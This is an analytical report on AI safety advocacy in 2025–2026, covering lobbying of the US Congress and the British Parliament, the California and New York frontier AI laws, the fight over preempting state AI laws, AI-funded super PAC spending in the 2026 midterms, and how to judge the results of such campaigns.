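Over two years the centre's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week. They also gave eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staff members, and held a day of demonstrations at which researchers showed officials what AI could do. Three offices accepted changes that the centre had suggested for draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office. The centre endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It also backed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Representative Tom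 Kean Jr., later sent AI companies a letter with wording similar to that of the centre's candidate survey.

Even people who worked at the centre do not know how much difference this work made. In May 2025, as the centre was running out of money, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The centre had asked for such a law, but Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades and other groups wanted the bill too.

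The centre closed because most institutional funders in the field would not support it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it several times, but that was not enough. Green-Lowe and others from the centre blame the funders' priorities, saying that grant-makers employ far more academics than advocates, prefer projects with quick and visible results, and hold lobbying groups to a much higher standard because they fear making AI a partisan issue. The funders also worried about duplicated meetings, but the centre's defenders say that a legislator's staff member who becomes interested in AI risk usually wants more meetings.

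Critics familiar with the funding decisions put more of the blame on the centre. They say it hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early.

Funders may have objected to the centre's message, its management or both, and their other grants don't show which. Open Philanthropy, which did not fund the centre, recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was not against all lobbying. But that group works on a wide range of issues, whereas the centre talked mainly about catastrophe. The case shows that a lobbying group can get hundreds of meetings and several changes to draft bills without securing its own future. We can't tell from it whether frank talk about extinction works in Congress, because the centre closed in 2025, the year before members began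 negotiating seriously over catastrophic risk.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI has used an equally blunt message in Britain, with more visible results. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff briefing politicians. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement, according to lgonza. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the total was above 125 by the end of July.

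About 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of people must have signed by email or before their meeting. This fits García Martínez's account of how the campaign grew. The first ten signatures were the hardest, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily from more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed.

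lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and judges it among the fastest and cheapest. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similarly small staff. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They disclose this, but they also class ControlAI's request as a demanding one, which is debatable. The statement mentions extinction and says superintelligence would compromise national security, but the only action it requests is for the government to keep its promise of binding rules. It does not call for the ban that ControlAI wants.

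The other campaigns also show that signatures are a poor predictor of legislation. Zero Hour has 246 parliamentary supporters, nearly twice as many as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask persuaded 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the Commons, to sign a motion supporting a climate law, and Parliament passed such a law three and a half years after the campaign began. The Big Ask also had more than 100 partner organisations and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. In May, ControlAI's supporters included only about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons.

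The signatures ControlAI collected have nevertheless led to action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, having drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, including at least two who had signed the statement.

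Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists Sobel's clause for debate in the Commons on 16 June. MPs rejected another proposed clause, for a register of hostile foreign powers, by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. There is no sign that Sobel's clause became part of the bill. Six weeks later Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, was still hoping the government would formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

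In September Sobel introduced the full ban that ControlAI had drafted. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. But it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law without government support, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

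ControlAI can fairly claim to have caused the bill, since it wrote the text and had briefed Parliament for nearly two years. It has a weaker claim to have changed government policy. Ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. A small group could never match a whole industry's total, but ControlAI has mainly lobbied politicians who can raise an issue and seldom those who decide what becomes law.

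The same method has spread abroad. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Several safety organisations also gave evidence at Canadian parliamentary committee hearings on AI risk.

### Two laws in California and one in New York

Safety advocates have had their clearest results in state legislatures. SB 1047, California's first attempt, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo yearly audits. Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored the bill with Senator Scott Wiener. They helped with the text, recruited supporters and got it through both houses by wide margins.

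Anthropic asked for amendments before the bill passed, and Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. People outside his office cannot tell how much the lobbying influenced him.

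Newsom also made the next bill easier to write by asking a group of experts for advice. Their report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas. The advocates gave up most of what the companies had disliked, including the special liability rules and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and three weeks later Newsom signed it, exactly a year after his veto.

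SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The advocates' main contribution was to return with a text that the governor could accept. They were also lucky that the US Senate had rejected a federal moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, since the moratorium could have made their effort pointless.

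In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. They worked closely with the Secure AI Project, a group that lobbies state legislatures. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

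Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken New York's RAISE Act. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Hochul used this power to bring the act much closer to California's SB 53. She signed it in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to drop the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and gained an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

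Hochul and the companies weakened the bill and probably had more influence than the advocates over its final terms. But there would have been no bill without Bores, Gounardes and the Secure AI Project. California's law also helped, because the largest companies were already preparing to comply with its similar requirements. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a transparency and accountability law for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

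### The fight over state laws in Congress

Technology companies had been asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tried to preserve it in the Senate by tying it to federal broadband money. AI safety groups lobbied against it alongside unions, child safety campaigners and musicians, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

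Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the most direct effect on the outcome. She and Cruz agreed a five-year compromise that would have protected some state laws on children and artists, but she then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and others voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Safety groups helped hold the coalition together, but Republican senators probably found governors and attorneys general from their own party harder to ignore.

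By November, Republicans were again looking for a bill that could carry preemption of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

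Federal pressure may have had some effect on state AI laws, even though an executive order can't repeal them. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already overrode parts of laws like Colorado's.

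Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a compromise called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also included whistleblower protection and independent organisations to verify companies' work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

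Accounts differ on what the draft would have done to SB 53 and similar laws. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law. But Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Roll Call noted that the draft drew no distinction between federalizing those laws and preempting them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but it too opposed the draft because of preemption.

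In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

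Safety groups had wanted this change since June, and some had run advertisements against Trahan. Their pressure may have changed her mind, but the election may have too, because it meant she needed fewer Republican votes in the House. Either way, her new position is some evidence for the groups' strategy of holding out for better terms. Leicht had worried that the advertisements would frighten off politicians with new ideas, but that did not happen with Trahan.

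Waiting has a drawback, however. As of late November, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, but none of the federal duties in the June draft had become law either. The current Congress ends in early January, when every unfinished bill lapses, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers and find new co-sponsors. An advocate who expects AI to automate coding in 2028 might reasonably have preferred a worse deal in 2026 to waiting for a better one.

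### Judging the work by its results

Each of these campaigns can point to some success, so funders need a way to compare outcomes as different as securing a meeting and passing a law. One option is to rank outcomes from easiest to hardest to achieve. Committee approval would rank quite high, but it is still a long way from enactment. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

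| Outcome | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Center for AI Policy: 406 in two years | The office may do nothing afterwards |
| Public support | ControlAI: at least 125 signatures | Signing may commit a politician to very little |
| Sponsorship | Eleven MPs on Sobel's shutdown clause | Most proposals go no further |
| Change to a draft | Three offices accepted the centre's edits | The bill may fail, or others may have asked for the same edit |
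| Committee approval | Eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026 | Leaders may never schedule a vote |
| Passage | SB 1047 in 2024 | The governor or president may veto it |
| Law in force | SB 53 since January 2026 | A later law may override it, or nobody may enforce it |

Meetings are the easiest of these to count, but also to inflate. A group can raise its total by visiting friendly offices twice or meeting junior staff who have no part in the bill. Meetings in different countries are also hard to compare. The centre mostly met congressional staff, while 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians.

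Counting the laws passed can also mislead, because a group may take credit for a law that would have passed without it. The better measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose one group holds 400 meetings and raises a bill's chance of passing from 50 to 51 per cent. Another holds 20 meetings, mostly with committee staff, and raises the chance of an equally good bill from 10 to 15 per cent. The second group has had five times the effect, or 100 times as much per meeting, but the first is far more likely to be able to tell its donors that its bill passed.

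Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but some kinds of evidence are more informative than a list of meetings. A funder can compare a bill's text before and after a group proposed changes, and check whether anyone else had asked for them. It can also ask legislative staff who do not depend on the group which outside advice they used. For young organisations, it makes sense to look at progress from one stage to the next, such as how many of last year's meetings have led to a sponsor or an amendment. A funder that insisted on an enacted law within a year would have abandoned the California campaign after Newsom's veto.

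## Spending money on elections

Lobbyists have to work with whoever holds a seat, but donors can try to change who holds it, or give the current holder a reason to think about the next election before voting on an AI bill. In 2026 the AI industry and its critics both tried this on a large scale for the first time. Their super PACs supplied less than 1 per cent of the cost of that year's federal elections, which International Business Times put at nearly $12 billion (*The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion*, 2026).

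### How election money might change policy

The most obvious way to influence policy through election spending is to help allies win. The value of this depends on how much the money raises an ally's chance of winning and how differently the opponent would have acted. Suppose $1 million raises a friendly candidate's chance from 50 to 52 per cent. A donor then pays $50 million on average for each extra seat in a House of 435 members, and gains nothing if the opponent would have voted the same way. An ally is worth more than one vote if they write bills and persuade colleagues, as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores did in their state legislatures.

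Donors can also frighten or reassure sitting legislators. An industry group that defeats the sponsor of one AI law hopes to deter other politicians from sponsoring the next. By contrast, Public First co-leader Brad Carson wants officials who regulate AI to know that they will not stand alone, according to Axios. Because a single race might influence hundreds of legislators, a network may spend far more on it than the seat itself seems worth. But a network can afford only a few campaigns this expensive. Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, after its campaign against Bores had cost about $8 million, so it could have paid for roughly four more like it.

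Finally, giving money may help donors meet policymakers. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were constituents, and told the others that they were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when they expected donors.

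The experiment measured who would come to a meeting but not what they did afterwards. Later research gives some reason to doubt that campaign contributions bring companies much in return. *Quid Pro Quo?*, by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020), looked at companies whose PACs had supported candidates in close races. If those companies could expect valuable favours, their share prices should have risen when their candidates won, but the paper found no such gain. Corporate PACs can give each candidate only a few thousand dollars, though, so the result may not apply to a super PAC that spends millions. Safety groups have also got many meetings with congressional staff without giving anything, so money would probably help them most with reaching the members themselves.

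### The crypto industry's example

Both AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up an enormous fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation it opposed, and gave generously to actual or potential allies in both parties.

In 2024 crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 seats, according to Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). They spent $40.1 million of that on one Senate race in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake, one of these super PACs, took credit almost immediately. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending.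 That is plausible, but the 2024 elections also gave control of Congress and the White House to Republicans, most of whom were friendly to crypto, so the law might have passed anyway.

Like Fairshake, Leading the Future planned from the start to support friendly politicians in both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. Public First, which also works with both parties, followed a few months later and gave legislators who wanted stronger rules a well-funded backer too.

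Leading the Future's advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which examined more than 300 online campaigns, describes one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may win a candidate's gratitude, but the election result is not evidence that voters want lighter rules for AI.

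The networks are also closer on policy than their opposing ad campaigns suggest. Leading the Future supports the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act, and Carson told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. The networks disagree mainly about how much Congress should require before it overrides state laws.

Two smaller groups reversed Fairshake's method by attacking candidates they saw as allies of the industry. Guardrails Alliance takes money from teachers' and professors' unions and from technology workers. Karthik Ganapathy leads Tomorrow Together with Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage says both groups want to make AI industry money politically toxic and to make Democrats the party that opposes it. That aim conflicts with Public First's plan to win support in both parties.

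### What the published totals count

Reports of how much AI groups spent in 2026 differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditure by AI-focused super PACs in federal races, in Transformer's tracker on 6 November |
| $79 million | The same kind of spending across 68 House and Senate seats, in White's tracker on 3 November |
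| $112 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together, in the general election only |
| $63 million | Public First's own total for its network |

Transformer's tracker takes its data directly from official filings, according to *About This Tracker*. White uses the same filings, so the gap between $72.3 million and $79 million probably comes from different decisions about which committees count as AI-focused. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, takes the $112 million total from White's tracker. That total leaves out the primaries, where AI groups spent most of their money.

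Public First's own total must include more than the independent expenditure that Transformer recorded, because the tracker shows just $44.4 million for all the safety and anti-industry groups combined. It presumably also includes advertisements about policy by the network's non-profit arm. Similarly, the $125 million that Leading the Future said it raised in the second half of 2025 included money raised by affiliated super PACs and non-profits, and the main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million, according to the news site NOTUS.

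These totals exclude state elections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates.

### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks competed directly in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It is so Democratic that the party's primary would almost certainly decide who replaced Nadler.

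Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act as a state assemblyman, entered the primary in October 2025. In November, Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress. In one of its first advertisements, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. It kept attacking Bores even after the weakened act became law, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

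*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to support him. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts their total at over $18 million, including roughly $12 million from Public First, while Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. No AI group spent heavily on the favourite, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher.

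Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came a close second in a field of five, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. He also supported a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not.

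Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, considered the result an embarrassment for Public First, which had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of regulation. Carson called it a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because safety donors had shown how much they could raise. He also claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

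Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that it would not have been crazy for Leading the Future to back Bores, since Lasher could be worse for the industry.

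Calvin's explanation is hard to check because a little-known candidate in an open race often gains support once the campaign begins, and Bores also had $18 million of help. Nobody can say how he would have done without the attacks or the money they attracted. About $27 million of spending had little effect on how Nadler's successor is likely to vote on AI safety, because voters chose one supporter of the RAISE Act over another.

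Both networks therefore have to justify the expense by its effect on other politicians. Leading the Future probably became less of a threat to them after Bores's defeat. The group did not celebrate the result, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Still, an ambitious legislator might notice that Bores, who led on the bill, lost to one of its co-sponsors, and conclude that it is safer to support AI regulation without being the lead sponsor.

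### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By the next morning they had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). Gage later counted a gain of more than 40 House seats.

The AI networks had largely avoided close general elections. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on general elections, most of it in safe seats. It lost all three of its races that Gage considers competitive, though Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers only South Carolina competitive.

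The table shows some of the closer contests. The spending figures come mainly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Candidate | Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million in support from Leading the Future's network | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana 1 | $590,000 in support from Leading the Future; attacks by Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
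| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina 1 | $509,000 in support from Leading the Future in the primary; $612,000 in attacks by Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Colorado 8 | $600,000 from Public First against his opponent | Won |
| Rhett Marques (Republican) | Alabama 2 | $960,000 in support from Public First in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Nebraska Senate | $263,000 in support from Public First in the primary | Won |

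A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network backed them. Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans backed by Public First. All the Democrats won, but Ricketts was the only Republican who did. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn the district to favour his party. Leading the Future's Republicans also lost their close races, so the industry's money alone does not explain those defeats.

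One of Public First's four Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills and will take a House seat in January. He has already got a reluctant governor to sign such a law, so having him in Congress may help safety groups more than several ordinary votes would.

It is unclear how much voters were thinking about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people tend to agree that a subject matters when a pollster asks about it directly. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues when the research firm Blue Rose polled more than 6,000 people earlier in the year, although it had grown in importance faster than any other issue. Hashim concludes that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

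### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were.

| Type of race | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
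| **All** | **92** | **84** | **91%** |

Fairshake's candidates won only slightly more than half of the races where the result was in doubt. If it had made small payments in another 74 races that its candidates were certain to win, its overall win rate would have risen to 95 per cent without changing any result. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to help candidates who lost, so its record looks very different when measured in dollars instead of races.

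The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that Fairshake's influence depended on legislators being afraid of it, and that they now have less reason to be. They still have some reason, since crypto groups had spent only about $170 million of their roughly $260 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

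Leading the Future's record in the primaries has the same weakness as Fairshake's. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates it had backed in completed primaries had won, but Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that two of those races were never close. The group had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, and both won more than half the vote and so avoided a run-off. Such spending may still be rational for a group that wants access to the future winner, but it should not count as evidence that the group can decide elections.

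### Eleven targets, eleven defeats

Two groups attacked industry allies, and all their targets lost in November. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five. Both targeted Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, so they had ten targets in total, nine of them Republicans.

Vulnerable Republicans had less than an even chance of winning in such a bad year for the party, so the defeat of all nine is weaker evidence that the attacks worked than it would be if the races had been even. With even chances, the probability of all nine losing would have been about one in 500. If each had an 85 per cent chance of losing without any attack, it would have been 0.85⁹, or about 23 per cent. Even that is too low, because it treats the races as independent, and a national swing large enough to defeat one of them would probably defeat most of the others too.

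The groups could also choose targets who were already at risk of losing, and many others were spending money too. Republican-aligned outside groups spent $360 million more than liberal ones nationwide and still lost several of the most expensive Senate races, so money was not the main influence on the results.

The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. His defeat is the most interesting of the ten because a Democratic wave cannot explain it, but it is only one case. The perfect record also excludes primaries. Guardrails Alliance spent $35,000 opposing Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary in which he led by 15 to 20 points.

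A group could test whether its attacks work by listing 20 similar candidates, attacking ten of them at random and comparing the two sets' vote shares. Few campaigners would accept this, because it means leaving some good targets alone. An easier alternative is to publish the list of targets early, with an independent forecast of each race, and see whether the targets do worse than predicted.

The attacks may also do harm that the results do not show. By the end of October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Republicans could reasonably conclude that AI safety money is meant to help Democrats, which is awkward while a Republican president can veto AI laws.

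### Do advertisements change votes?

Even in a calmer year, there would be reason to doubt that super PACs decided many general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Direct Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, campaigns called, visited or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compared their choices with those of people who had not been contacted. On average, the contact had about zero effect on whom people supported in general elections. Contact many months before the vote changed some minds, but the effect faded.

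They found that campaigns persuaded voters late in a general election only in unusual cases, when a candidate held a very unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care about it. Campaigns persuaded more voters in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party.

Most of those experiments tested personal contact, whereas super PACs mainly buy advertisements. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters had seen different amounts of advertising for each side. Between 2000 and 2018, the side that advertised more gained votes, and the gains were larger in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential elections. Voters usually know less about those candidates, so they can learn more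 from an advertisement.

These findings are compatible if advertising has a small effect that experiments on leaflets and phone calls would not detect. A small effect can decide a very close House race, but it would rarely save a candidate from a national swing of several points. The television study measured one side's advantage over the other, so it also suggests that an attack can fail if it provokes a larger reply. That may have happened to Leading the Future in Manhattan.

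### Choosing a race

The winners of the next general election will not take their seats until January 2029, which is after Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that automates coding. Someone who shares his timelines should care mostly about how sitting legislators behave in 2027 and 2028, when many of them will be worrying about a primary. Donors with longer timelines have more reason to build up a group of allies in Congress. Either kind of donor could ask the following questions before choosing a race:

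- Is the result really in doubt? White's tracker, as she explains in *Election results*, calls a race competitive if independent analysts rate it as a toss-up or only leaning to one side. A donor who ignores this can easily pay for a victory that was coming anyway.
- Would the opponent act differently on AI? The Bores campaign would have failed this test, at least for anyone who cared only about the seat.
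- Could the ally do more than vote? A likely member of the committee that writes AI law, or someone with a record of passing bills, deserves more money than a reliable backbencher.
- How much are others already spending? A further $600,000 would hardly register in the Ohio Senate race, but it was a serious sum in North Carolina's 1st District.
- Will the other side respond? If an attack on a candidate attracts twice as much money in support, the attacker may have done the candidate a favour.
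- What will other legislators conclude if the candidate loses? Abandoning an ally whom the industry is attacking could frighten them, but so could spending $18 million on that ally and losing.
- What would the same money achieve elsewhere? The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would have paid 40 lobbyists $200,000 each for a year.

Supporting candidates from both parties is a sensible precaution if a law will need votes from both. The defeats of Republicans backed by Public First in 2026 do not show that supporting them was a mistake, because nearly any group that backed Republicans in close races that year would have done badly.

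### What the next Congress could reveal

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thinks legislators will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after its defeats. Such a law would be a great success for safety groups but weak evidence that their election spending worked, since Democrats had made AI a priority and now have large majorities.

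The behaviour of individual members will be more informative. Public First backed Rutinel and other Democrats partly because they already agreed with it. If they sponsor more AI bills than new Democrats from similar districts, researchers would still need to compare their votes with what they had promised before the group backed them. Ricketts is a better test. If he supports binding rules for frontier companies when most Republican senators do not, the help he received in his primary could be one reason.

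Something similar applies to Leading the Future's allies in safe seats. Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that favour the industry, according to Rouhandeh. He was already fairly sympathetic to the industry, so a vote for broad preemption would be little evidence that the money had influenced him unless he had previously opposed the idea.

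Fear will be the hardest thing to observe, because a bill that nobody dares to sponsor leaves no record. One sign would be whether members in competitive seats act as lead sponsors of strict AI bills in 2027, and whether Leading the Future attacks any who do. The group ended the election with just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. For the Manhattan seat, it will also be possible to compare Lasher's bills with the ones Bores promised.

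## Putting the risk before the general public

Many of the super PACs' advertisements in 2026 had little to do with AI. Other campaigners warn the public about AI directly, through books, open letters, advertising and videos, and hope that voters will press politicians to act.

### From message to policy

For this to work, people have to see the message, believe it, care about it more than about most other issues, and do something that a politician will notice. The politician then has to respond. Campaigns lose people at every step, as in this example with invented numbers:

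| Step | Share of the previous row | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See a video about AI risk | | 1,000,000 |
| Watch enough to follow the argument | 20% | 200,000 |
| Come to believe it | 10% | 20,000 |
| Start to treat AI as a voting issue | 5% | 1,000 |
| Contact their representative | 10% | 100 |

Those 100 people, spread evenly over the 435 House districts, amount to about one for every four members. Their 100 emails would probably achieve nothing on their own if they produced signatures at the rate ControlAI's emails did in Britain. Doubling the share of believers who vote on the issue would help as much as reaching another million viewers.

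Many of the people AI safety campaigns try to reach seem to believe that AI is risky but not to care much about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many people who do care never act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, called this a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

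Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion influences politicians. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications specialist who works with non-profits, contrasts two well-known positions. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policy. Paul Burstein's review of the research found that public opinion does affect policy, and more so when people consider the issue important. If Burstein is right, campaigners may gain more by making people care about a view they already hold than by persuading others to adopt it.

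### What people think and what decides their votes

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Republicans and independents supported rules nearly as much as Democrats did (79 per cent compared with 88 per cent).

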